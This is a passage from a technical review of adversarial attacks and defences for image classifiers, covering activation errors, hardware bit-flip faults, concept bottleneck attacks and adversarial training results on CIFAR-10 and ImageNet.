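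Yoon and colleagues' results on five networks don't support a simple rule either. They placed denoisers trained on pixels in front of each network and tested it under the stronger iterative attack. With the better of two denoisers, accuracy rose by 30 points for ResNet V2-50, from 41.1 to 71.1 percent. It rose by 17 points for VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and by 16 for SENet-154, which has them.

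Yoon and colleagues suggest that ResNet V2-50 did well because it kept the scaled length of the error small. But they describe this network inconsistently, writing in one place that the length rises steeply at the last layer of every classifier and in another that it vanished there in ResNet V2-50. They also caution that all their attacks came from a ResNet, so other attacks might give a different ranking.

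There is less evidence on vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and combine information across patches using attention weights calculated from the current activations. An activation error can therefore change the weights as well as the values they multiply, which makes the Jacobian more complicated than in a ReLU network. Yun and colleagues report that their detector also works on the transformer ViT-B/16, so attacks apparently cause unusual activations there too. But the detector doesn't measure how errors grow from layer to layer, and none of the twelve combinations includes a transformer.

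### Changing a layer and checking the answer

Curves of error against depth can show only that a layer's error correlates with a wrong answer, because the attack disturbs every layer at once. They don't show which part of the error causes the wrong answer, or whether correcting that part at one layer is enough to correct the output. Testing this requires changing a layer's activations directly.

Asadi and colleagues made such a change by replacing the correlations between a layer's channels with those from a clean training image. After they repaired layer 7 under FGSM, the nearest neighbour had the correct class for 88.5 percent of images, up from 44.5 percent. The figure then fell to 61.0 percent at layer 10 and 54.5 percent at layer 13, and the network's accuracy was only 53.6 percent. The error that remained after the repair grew again in later layers, much as the remaining pixel error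 did in Inception v3.

A repair at layer 13 raised the network's accuracy to 91.1 percent, but this may have little to do with removing the error, because the repair seems to take much of the answer from the clean image it uses. Asadi and colleagues normally chose the clean image most similar to the attacked image in pixels. When they instead chose the one most similar at layer 13, which was usually of the wrong class, accuracy fell to 19.6 percent. Choosing a random image of the correct class gave 90.5 percent.

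*Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) describes a more selective intervention that disturbs chosen combinations of channels in a network's first layer. Disturbing some combinations severely disrupted the network's behaviour, and the most harmful combinations were largely the same for different types of attack. This is causal evidence that a few channels can account for much of the damage. Channels with larger weights also tended to be more vulnerable, but this is only a correlation, although larger weights would be expected to amplify errors more.

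Yun and colleagues test a case in which the attacker tries to avoid the usual signs of an attack. One part of their detector uses small networks trained on clean images to reconstruct earlier layers from the last hidden layer, and treats large, uneven reconstruction errors as suspicious. The other part measures how unstable the output is. For 1,000 successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10, they compared the gradient that favours misclassification with the gradient that lowers the reconstruction score. The two pointed in opposing directions for 99.8 percent of the examples, so an attacker has difficulty causing a misclassification while keeping the reconstruction score low.

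An attack could still overcome this difficulty. Yun and colleagues set the detector to raise false alarms on 5 percent of clean images and ran PGD on the classifier and the detector together, with a budget of 8/255. Among images that the network had classified correctly, 77 to 79 percent were then both misclassified and undetected. A misclassification therefore does not require the unusual activations that normally accompany one, at least as this detector measures them. The detector's score is not the same as the growth A_k, so some of these images may still have had a large jump at some layer.

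## Activation errors without output errors, and the reverse

A large activation error can leave a classifier's answer alone, while a much smaller one changes it. In the example network, the input (0.55, 0.50) gives the hidden activations (0.10, 1.05) and a margin of 0.45. Here are two errors added to those activations:

```
activation error:      (0.05, 0.30)    (0.073, −0.012)
length of the error:    0.304           0.074
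change in logit 0:      0.15           −0.231
change in logit 1:      0.15            0.219
new margin:             0.45            0
```

The first error is four times as long as the second, but it raises both logits equally, so the margin and the softmax probabilities stay the same. The second moves the activations to the decision boundary. Neither error requires unusual conditions. For example, the activations with the first error are the ones the network computes for the input (0.7125, 0.6375).

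### Null spaces

The error (0.05, 0.30) still changes the logits. An error e leaves them unchanged only if W2·e = 0, and the null space of W2, the set of vectors it maps to zero, contains only the zero vector. With a third hidden unit, the null space would also contain nonzero vectors. For example, if that unit had a weight of 1 into both logits, the rows of W2 would be (−3, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 1), and the error (0.05, 0.30, −0.15) or any multiple of it would leave both logits unchanged.

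A matrix with n columns and rank r has a null space of n − r dimensions, so a layer that produces fewer numbers than it receives always has a nonzero null space. The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 turns 512 activations into 10 logits. Its null space has at least 502 dimensions, and activation errors within it don't change the logits. An error in a random direction has, on average, about 2 percent of its squared length outside the null space. The gradient at the last layer has no component in the null space, so if an attacker changes the activations along the gradient, the whole change lies outside the null space.

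Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, apply the same reasoning to the input. If the first layer's null space contains nonzero vectors, anyone who knows the layer's weights can add one to an image without changing the activations from that layer onwards. They call such changes harmless perturbations. This condition is hard to meet, because first layers often produce more numbers than they receive. For example, a layer with 64 channels at each position of a CIFAR-10 image turns 3,072 numbers into 65,536. Chen and colleagues varied the output size by changing the stride, which is the spacing of the positions where the layer applies its weights. For layers whose null space contains only zero, they looked for the direction the layer stretches least, which they called the least harmful perturbation.

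They then measured the root mean square change in the output of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Disturbance of the image | At the smallest size tested | At 32 times that size |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 6.20 | 11.27 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 5.00 |
| Least harmful | 0.0003 | 0.0105 |
| Harmless | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The last row is rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. At the smallest size, the attack changed the output about 50 times as much as the noise did.

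Any perturbation splits into a part inside the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and only the perpendicular part affects the output. Chen and colleagues conclude that the size of a perturbation is not decisive for an attack. This is true in that an attacker can make a perturbation longer without making it more effective. But the perpendicular part cannot be longer than the whole perturbation, so a limit on its Euclidean length still limits the harm an attacker can do.

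Harmless perturbations depend on a network's weights, and those computed for one network considerably changed the outputs of another. Chen and colleagues suggest using such perturbations to identify a network, or to disguise private images before sending them to a server. Disguising images this way did not change the ResNet-50's accuracy, whereas adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered it by 32.46 percentage points.

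Nonlinear layers can also remove errors, but which errors they remove depends on the input. A ReLU removes errors in units that stay inactive, and max-pooling removes an error in any activation that was below the largest in its group and stays below it. Functions such as the sigmoid remove no errors because they give a different output for every input.

### One flipped bit

Hardware faults are a convenient way to test how activation errors relate to output errors, because an experimenter can put a known error into a single activation without changing the input. Such faults occur in practice when a high-energy particle or an unstable transistor flips a bit.

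In *MRFI*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a program that injects faults into a network and compares its activations with those of the clean run. They flipped one bit in the activations of the first convolutional layer of a VGG-11 and averaged the results over 10,000 images. The number of affected units grew quickly from layer to layer, until nearly every unit in the fully connected layers differed from its clean value. Accuracy was 76.49 percent both with and without the fault.

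Huang and colleagues point out that counting the affected units is a poor way to judge a fault. The average size of the error stayed fairly stable with depth, so the later layers spread the error over more units without making it much larger overall. Flipping a bit in a weight of the same layer caused larger errors and lowered accuracy to 76.34 percent. This is expected because a convolutional layer reuses each weight at every position in the image, while a faulty activation starts at only one position.

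A single activation fault can matter. In a separate test of the program's speed, Huang and colleagues recorded an accuracy of 68.87 percent without faults and 68.33 percent with one fault per run. An average like this mixes many trivial bit flips with a few disastrous ones.

The difference comes from how computers store numbers. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits that set its scale, and ten fraction bits that set its exact value within that scale. The first hidden activation in the example network is 0.10, and flipping one of its bits gives:

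```
bit flipped             new activation    logits               class
lowest fraction bit      0.1000            0.75,  0.30          0
sign bit                −0.10              1.35, −0.30          0
highest exponent bit     about 6,550       about ∓19,650        1
```

In the last row, the negative logit is the one for class 0. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies this activation by 65,536, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by 0.00006. Huang and colleagues found the same order in VGG-11, where flips in the high exponent bits did the most harm, flips in the sign bit did less, and flips in the fraction bits did very little.

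A fault's effect on the output also depends on where the fault occurs. When each layer of the VGG-11 had its own numerical scale, sensitivity to faults varied more between channels within a layer than between layers, but it varied widely between layers in a ResNet-18 that used a single scale throughout. Faults near the centre of the ResNet's activation maps also changed the output more than faults near the edges. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because most ImageNet photographs have their subject in the middle.

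In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) flipped random bits in the 32-bit floating-point activations and weights of five vision networks, two of them classifiers. Only about 1 to 3 percent of the flips changed the prediction without producing an invalid number that would have revealed the fault. This is close to what the storage format suggests, since a random flip has a 1 in 32 (3.1 percent) chance of hitting the highest exponent bit.

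Geissler and colleagues also compared these hardware faults with noise, blur and reduced contrast in the input. A harmful hardware fault typically raised a few activations greatly, while a harmful input fault shifted many slightly. They trained a decision tree to detect both patterns from the distribution of activations at each layer. On ResNet-50, 97.6 percent of its alarms were correct and it caught 99.4 percent of the harmful errors. A version that used only three measurements from three layers did almost as well, at 96.7 and 99.5 percent.

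### Clipping abnormal activations

If harmful faults mostly produce very large activations, a simple remedy is to limit the size of activations. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, a tool that does this to a trained network without retraining it on injected faults.

Ranger sets its limits by running the network on a sample of its training data (20 percent in the tests) and recording the largest activation at each activation layer. It then inserts an operation that replaces any larger value with this maximum. It applies the same limit to pooling and similar steps that follow, because a fault can occur between two activation layers. In one of the paper's examples, the first activation layer has a limit of 10 and the second a limit of 1,000, and a fault in the pooling step between them turns a 2 into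 1,026. If Ranger clipped only the activation layers, the value would still be 1,000 after the second one, and a convolution could have already copied the error into every channel. Clipping the pooling step as well reduces the value to 10.

A value clipped by Ranger is usually still wrong. The method depends on the later layers and the margin to absorb the remaining error, much as they absorb the error from a flipped fraction bit. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman tested this on six classifiers by flipping one random bit per run in 32-bit fixed-point numbers. On average, 14.92 percent of the faults caused a misclassification without Ranger and 0.44 percent with it. For LeNet, the rate fell from about 20 percent to zero. Clipping didn't lower any network's accuracy when there were no faults, and it added about 0.5 percent to the computation.

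The unprotected rate is far higher than the 1 to 3 percent that Geissler and colleagues reported. The number formats probably explain part of the gap, because a fixed-point number can have many high bits that each add a large amount.

These tests used only ten inputs per network, all of which the network classified correctly without faults. They also left out faults in the last layer, where clipping doesn't help because the values there are the scores. The misclassification rate is a poor measure of how much output error remains. That error is easier to see in two networks that steer a car, because they output an angle and have no margin between classes to absorb it. With two to five flipped bits, Ranger cut the failure rate from 47.55 to 0.87 percent for two classifiers, but only from 58.38 to 6.97 percent for the steering networks.

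Clipping would not correct the example network's output under its worst fault. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, neither hidden activation can exceed 2, so 2 is the natural clipping limit. Clipping 6,550 to 2 removes nearly all of the activation error, but the logits are then −4.95 and 6.00, and the answer is still wrong because the only other hidden unit cannot outweigh the faulty one.

Adversarial inputs are harder for any such limit to catch. The FGSM attack on the example network raises the first activation from 0.10 to 0.30, well inside the normal range, so clipping at 2 doesn't change it. Geissler and colleagues similarly note that detectors that use only the maximum activation miss the subtler shifts that input faults cause.

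### Wrong concepts, right class

A concept bottleneck model, in which the units of one layer stand for labelled concepts, consists of two parts: a function g that turns an image into a score for each concept, and a function f that computes the class from those scores. Training penalises errors in both:

total loss = loss on the class + λ · loss on the concepts

The constant λ sets the weight of the concepts. Designers can train both parts jointly, or train g first and then f on g's outputs, which is called sequential training. A concept with a score of at least 0.5 normally counts as present.

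This design is appealing because people can read the concepts as an explanation of the class. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could falsify the explanation without changing the predicted class. Their erasure attack removes a concept that the model had detected, their introduction attack adds concepts that it had not, and a third attack combines the two. All three take small gradient steps on the image, using a loss that favors changing the chosen concepts and preserving the original class's score. They stop if the class changes.

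They used three datasets: handwritten digits with 12 concepts, photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and knee X-rays with 10 medical concepts and a severity grade. The model outputs this grade as a number, so the last task isn't strictly classification. For each dataset, they took 500 random test images and skipped those where the model got the answer or too many of the concepts wrong. The erasure attack removed the following percentages of the targeted concepts:

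| Training method | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Joint, with defence | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18 | 23 | 1 |

Hybrid training trains only the concept part for the first half of the epochs and the whole model for the second half. When an attack on the jointly trained models had no term for the concepts, it erased at most 4 percent of them, so attacking the image doesn't automatically cause these errors.

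Some of the erased concepts may have changed very little, since a drop in the score from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as erasure. The knee results are better evidence of large activation errors, because Sinha and colleagues counted a knee concept as changed only if its value moved by more than 2. The limit on changes to the bird images was also generous, at 0.2 per pixel value, more than six times the usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10.

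The defence is a form of adversarial training aimed at the concepts. At each step, the program perturbs the training image to increase the concept loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the sum of the class loss, the ordinary concept loss and an adversarial loss. The paper is inconsistent about the adversarial loss, which compares the concepts with their labels in the text but the class with its label in the pseudocode.

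The defence worked less evenly against the introduction attack. On birds, the number of new concepts, as a share of the original ones, fell from 33 to 13 percent with joint training, but only from 31 to 23 percent with hybrid training. The defence also made the classifiers' output less accurate on undisturbed images. With hybrid training, the error rate for bird species rose from 21 to 28 percent, and the concept error rose from 11 to 18 percent. On the X-rays, the grade became less accurate but the concepts became slightly more accurate.

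All of these attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking may account for some of the near-total protection of the knee model.

### Right concepts, wrong class

In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) reversed the aim by designing an attack that changes the class while keeping every concept on the same side of the threshold. The attack adds a check to PGD for concepts whose scores are close to the threshold. If the next change to a pixel would push such a concept across, the attack cancels or reverses that change. It succeeds if the class changes before any concept crosses the threshold, and fails as soon as one crosses.

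| Dataset | Their attack (%) | Ordinary PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 57.4 | 16.2 |
| Drawn shapes, 10 classes, 5 concepts | 35.5 | 31.4 |
| Drawn shapes, 21 classes, 9 concepts | 26.6 | 22.5 |

The percentages are shares of the correctly classified test images. The attack is possible because the part of the model that predicts the class uses the exact concept scores, while a person sees only "present" or "absent". Suppose a model chooses class A when the first concept has the higher score and class B when the second does. If an attack moves the scores from (0.9, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.9), both concepts remain present but the class changes from A to B. Each score has changed by 0.3, but a person who sees only the rounded values can't see the change.

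Rounding the scores before the model uses them to predict the class would rule out this attack, because identical rounded concepts would then always give the same class. Opsahl and Antun tried rounding for a different purpose, and it substantially lowered the standard bottleneck model's accuracy on birds. The exact scores evidently carry information about the class that the rounded concepts don't, and the attack changes the class by altering those scores while leaving the rounded concepts the same.

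The high figure for birds needs some caution because the models had barely learned the concepts. About half the images had 15 or more of the 112 concepts wrong, which Opsahl and Antun consider no better than guessing. The shapes are a fairer test because the models learned those concepts properly. On shapes, the special attack beat ordinary PGD by only about 4 points, so most of its successes may not have needed the extra check.

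The predicted class can also change while the concepts stay identical if other features reach the output through a connection that bypasses the concept layer. Opsahl and Antun propose models with such a connection. Rounding the concepts hardly affected the accuracy of these models, which suggests that the models rely heavily on the bypass. The models should therefore be open to the same kind of attack even with rounded concepts, but Opsahl and Antun attacked only the standard design.

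### False alarms in labelled units

Labels that researchers attach to units after training fit less well than trained concepts. Dalal and colleagues took theirs from a ResNet50V2 that recognises types of scene. They had labelled the 64 units of its last hidden layer with a program that searches about two million Wikipedia categories. For each label, they collected images with and without the concept from Google and recorded how often the unit became active. The thresholds in the last three columns are percentages of the unit's maximum activation:

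| Label | With the concept, above 0 | Without, above 0 | Without, above 20% | Without, above 40% | Without, above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | 83.6 | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Central reservation | 95.5 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| Skyscraper, one unit | 98.7 | 70.4 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| Skyscraper, four units together | 80.6 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The unit for "central reservation" is active for almost any image, so its activation is weak evidence that an image contains one. Requiring four units to be active at once gives far fewer false alarms for skyscrapers, but misses about a fifth of the real skyscrapers.

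The rates also depend on the images. On 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, the scene collection used to train the network, the false alarm rate for "building" at activations above zero fell from 43.4 to 11.5 percent. The rate for "cross walk" at activations above 40 percent of the maximum rose from 1.5 to 9.8 percent.

Dalal and colleagues did not test whether a false alarm affects the predicted scene. It might not, because the unit's outgoing weights may be small, or errors in other units may cancel its effect on the margin, as happens with the error (0.05, 0.30) in the example network. A direct test would be to set the unit to zero on the images without its concept and count how often the predicted scene changes.

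## Adversarial training on perturbed inputs

At each step of adversarial training, a program perturbs the training images to cause errors, then adjusts the network's weights to classify the perturbed images more accurately. The basic method penalises only wrong outputs, so any reduction in activation errors is a by-product.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the largest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a maximisation inside a minimisation:

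minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Here θ stands for all the network's weights and δ for the change to the image. The training loop has four steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with the current weights. Bartoldson and colleagues start from a random point within the budget and run ten PGD steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
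4. Calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The loop then moves on to the next batch and generates new attacks, because an image misclassified under the old weights may be classified correctly under the new ones. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. PGD can miss the worst change within the budget, so the loop gives no guarantee, unlike certified training, which uses proven bounds.

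One update of the example network is short enough to do by hand. FGSM moves the input (0.55, 0.50) to (0.60, 0.45), where the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.68. With a learning rate of 0.1 (the factor that scales each adjustment), the rows of W1 become (1.76, −2.18) and (1.04, 1.03), and those of W2 become (−2.98, 1.07) and (2.98, −0.07). The same two inputs then give:

```
                                  before      after
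margin, clean input                0.45        1.24
margin, attacked input            −0.75        0.82
length of the activation error     0.20        0.07
length of the output error         0.85        0.30
```

The attacked input is now classified correctly, with a smaller output error and a wider clean margin. The second layer's gain has hardly changed (4.24 before, 4.21 after), so the output error shrank because of the first layer. The first layer's weights amplify the disturbance almost as much as before, but the first hidden unit is now off in the clean run, with a sum of −0.13, so the ReLU removes the part of the error below zero. An ordinary update on the clean input would also have corrected the answer under this attack, but with a margin of only 0.14.

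### Penalising the output error directly

The basic objective asks only for a low loss on the attacked image. TRADES, a variant from the 2019 paper *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, also penalises the difference between the clean and the attacked output:

loss = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p is the list of softmax probabilities. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they differ more. The second term doesn't contain the label, so it penalises a large shift in the probabilities even if the top class stays the same. For the original example network and its FGSM input, the cross-entropy is 0.49 and the divergence is 0.18. With β = 5, the total is 1.38, and most of it comes from the divergence term.

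*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) only partly supports the expectation that a larger β lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. As β rose from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.21 to 93.07 percent, but robust accuracy peaked at β = 3 and then fell slightly.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

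Madry and colleagues established PGD as the attack for this loop in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The table below compares their CIFAR-10 network with newer ones at perturbations of about 8/255. Their published result largely held up under AutoAttack. The first four rows come from RobustBench in April 2026, and the last from Wu and colleagues' own test. A WideResNet is a residual network with extra channels in each layer.

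| Training | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Madry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

RobustBench also lists a version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network that suppresses small variations of the hidden activations around their mean. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 75.28 percent. An attack that works around the suppression's effect on the gradients lowered the accuracy to 73.10 percent, slightly below the original network's. So the suppression seems to have hindered AutoAttack without making the network more robust.

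ImageNet tests usually allow an L∞ change of up to 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported an AutoAttack accuracy of 71.0 percent at this limit, 11.4 points above the previous record. The network was a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, and its training data included a collection of about a billion images.

### Model size, synthetic images and compute

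Synthetic images made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use generative models to produce millions more in the same ten classes. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer for 1,000 epochs with different shares of synthetic images. Raising the share from zero to 90 percent increased clean accuracy from 77.16 to 94.40 percent and accuracy under 40-step PGD from 56.85 to 73.77 percent.

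Vision transformers need a lot of data, which may exaggerate the effect. But two WideResNets on RobustBench, both from one paper on a variant of the KL loss, also show a gap. One reached 57.09 percent accuracy under AutoAttack after training without synthetic images, and a slightly shallower one reached 67.73 percent after training with 20 million synthetic images.

Increasing model size and training time added less. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer, with 85 million parameters, scored 71.31 percent under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs. Tripling its training time raised this to 72.52 percent, while training a 302-million-parameter network for the original 2,000 epochs raised it to 72.17 percent. The best result came from training the larger network for 10,000 epochs. Switching from a WideResNet to a transformer accounts for little by itself, since a WideResNet with 267 million parameters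 reached 70.69 percent after 2,000 epochs on the same number of synthetic images, though the transformer needed far fewer parameters to match it.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss with the formula

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. A, a and b are fitted constants. B and E depend on image quality, so better images lower both the part of the loss that more data can remove and the part that remains however much data there is. When the images were good, the most efficient use of extra compute was to enlarge the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate. With poor images, more of the compute had to go into the network.

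Their best network used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors used to train large AI models. We can have little confidence in the details of this extrapolation because it spans nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method would change it. It is still a strong reason to doubt that scale alone will close the gap.

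People also scored only about 90 percent on the attacked images in a small test. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the errors to images that no longer match their original label. In one example, AutoAttack altered a picture of a horse so much that people no longer called it a horse. An adversarial example must keep its true class, and such an image does not, so a perfect score on this benchmark may not be a sensible goal.

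### Smaller errors inside the network

In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared activation errors in networks with and without adversarial training. They treated each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron and defined its sensitivity as the L1 norm of its activation error divided by the number of activations in the channel, averaged over many pairs of clean and attacked images. To compare layers, they also calculated a sensitivity ratio, which divides the L1 norm of the error by that of the clean activations, giving the relative activation error for each channel.

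They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, one ordinarily and one on an equal mix of clean images and images attacked with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the sensitivity ratios under PGD at the last four convolutional layers, before the ReLU, with the accuracy below:

| Layer | Ordinary, 2/255 | Adversarial, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 1.18 | 0.42 |
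| 11 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 1.42 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 1.48 | 0.23 | 1.88 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy (%) | 20.6 | 72.2 | 0.1 | 37.2 |

Adversarial training reduced the activation errors at every layer in the table, and the ratio fell between the last two layers instead of rising. Absolute sensitivities also fell. The accuracy figures are needed to interpret these results because smaller activation errors alone could reflect only a change of scale, as in the rescaled example network.

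Zhang and colleagues measured activation errors and misclassifications, but not the output error. Their results therefore don't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from smaller errors in the hidden layers, how much from a less sensitive last layer and how much from wider margins.

The ratios rise steeply after each ReLU, from 1.54 to 20.59 at layer 12 of the ordinary network, because the ReLU shrinks the clean activations by a larger factor than it shrinks the error. Zhang and colleagues wrongly infer from this rise that ReLU layers amplify errors, but a ReLU can't make an error larger. In an extreme case, the first hidden unit of the retrained example network, the attack moves the sum from −0.13 to 0.07, a ratio of about 1.6. After the ReLU the error is only 0.07, but the clean activation is zero, so the ratio is infinite.

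The most sensitive channels tended to contribute more to the wrong answer. For attacks aimed at a chosen class, Zhang and colleagues ranked the channels in the last hidden layer by their activation multiplied by their weight into that class's logit. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking by sensitivity averaged 0.43 over the ten classes of CIFAR-10. This correlation is moderate, so many sensitive channels must contribute little to the chosen class.

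They then added a term to adversarial training that penalises activation errors in the most sensitive tenth of the channels in layers 8 to 13. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 37.4 to 39.6 percent. Penalising all channels gave 37.9 percent, and penalising a random tenth gave 35.5 percent, which is worse than no penalty, so the choice of channels evidently matters. The targeted penalty greatly reduced sensitivity in these layers but raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, and that gain was measured under ten-step PGD rather than the stronger AutoAttack.

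*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) instead defines a neuron's sensitivity by the smallest change to its output that causes a misclassification, so a larger value means a less sensitive neuron. In the example network, the adversarial update raises this value from 0.075 to 0.21 for the first hidden unit. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' measure, this value depends on the margin and the later weights. It doesn't show whether any permitted change to the input could produce such an activation error.

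### Keeping clean and attacked features alike

An earlier attempt to control activation errors came from Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. They wanted hidden units to respond to the same objects in clean and attacked images. A unit in VGG-16 that usually responded to bird heads, for instance, also responded to attacked images of other things that the network misclassified as birds. Their training loss has three terms:

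loss = 0.5 · loss on x + 0.5 · loss on x′ + 0.1 · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²

Here φ gives the activations of the last convolutional layer. The third term penalises the activation error itself, because correct outputs don't guarantee similar activations.

Dong and colleagues used adversarial training to retrain three ImageNet classifiers. They then measured the average distance between an attacked image's activations and those of clean images in its original class, and divided it by the usual distance between clean images in that class. They also divided the attacked image's distance to the attacker's target class by the usual distance between the two classes. A value near 1 is normal for both ratios.

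| Network | Original class, before and after | Target class, before and after | Clean accuracy (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07, 0.98 | 0.80, 0.90 | 54.53, 49.89 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26, 0.99 | 0.73, 0.92 | 68.20, 62.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34, 0.98 | 0.76, 0.87 | 66.38, 64.24 |

After retraining, the attacked images lay at a normal distance from their original class but still somewhat too close to the target class. These ratios are only indirect evidence about activation errors, because they compare an attacked image with other images rather than with its own clean version. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy is a proxy for the output error.

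Accuracy on the attacked images rose from under 1 percent to between 41 and 46 percent. However, Dong and colleagues had computed these images on the original networks, so the attacks weren't designed to fool the retrained ones. When they ran FGSM on the retrained networks with a budget of 5/255, accuracy was only 3.8 percent for AlexNet, 10.2 percent for VGG-16 and 3.6 percent for ResNet-18. They didn't report results for training without the third term, so its contribution to the improvement is unknown.

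### Lost accuracy and unfamiliar perturbations

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on clean images. It fell from 91.1 to 85.1 percent for Zhang and colleagues' VGG-16, and from 73.0 to 63.4 percent for a ResNet-18 on 200 classes of ImageNet. Synthetic data has made this drop much smaller on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues reached 95.76 percent, which is higher than the ordinary WideResNet's accuracy on RobustBench, but the comparison is unfair because the best ordinary classifiers now get nearly every CIFAR-10 image right.

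The protection also depends on the kind of perturbation used in training. An L∞ budget of 8/255 excludes large changes to a few pixels, so the network never trains on them. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained VGG-16 kept 37.4 percent accuracy under L∞ PGD but only 13.4 percent under the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack has no fixed budget, so part of the drop reflects larger changes. Researchers still tend to train separate networks for separate norms, as Wu and colleagues did for their best L2 result, 86.06 percent at a budget of 0.5.

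Adversarial training gives some protection against perturbations that were not used in training. At the highest of five levels of Gaussian noise, the adversarially trained VGG-16 classified 79.5 percent of images correctly, compared with 39.9 percent for the ordinary one. On ImageNet, Wang's network improved on earlier records by 14.2 points for L2 attacks and 12.9 points for L1 attacks, though neither type was used in its training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that vision networks resisted unfamiliar L1 and L2 attacks better when they began with several convolutional layers instead of a single step that cuts the image into patches.

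Hidden layers are another gap. Kumari and colleagues argue that networks trained on attacked inputs remain vulnerable to perturbations of their hidden activations.

### The collapse of one-step training

The attack accounts for most of the computation in training, so replacing the ten PGD steps with one FGSM step makes training faster. But it can also cause a sudden failure that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, call catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high, so a developer who tests only with FGSM would not notice the failure.

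After the adversarial update, the example network's first hidden unit is off at (0.55, 0.50), so a single FGSM step from there can miss a nearby misclassification, as it did from (0.48, 0.52) before the update. With a budget of 0.10, the step reaches a point where the margin is 1.01, but the network misclassifies (0.65, 0.40), which is within the same budget and has a margin of −0.35.

The remaining weakness comes from the weights into and out of the first hidden unit. Further FGSM training on this input wouldn't change them, because the unit is also off at the points FGSM generates. This is only a small-scale analogue of the collapse, since real networks have far more units and training images.

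Wong and colleagues found that starting the single step from a random point helps, and that training can stop as soon as accuracy under PGD drops. Their network reaches 83.34 percent clean accuracy and 43.21 percent under AutoAttack on RobustBench. Madry and colleagues' larger network, trained with a multi-step attack, is less than a point higher under AutoAttack, at 44.04 percent, so one-step training can work if it is checked with PGD.

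### Retraining on inputs that activate particular units

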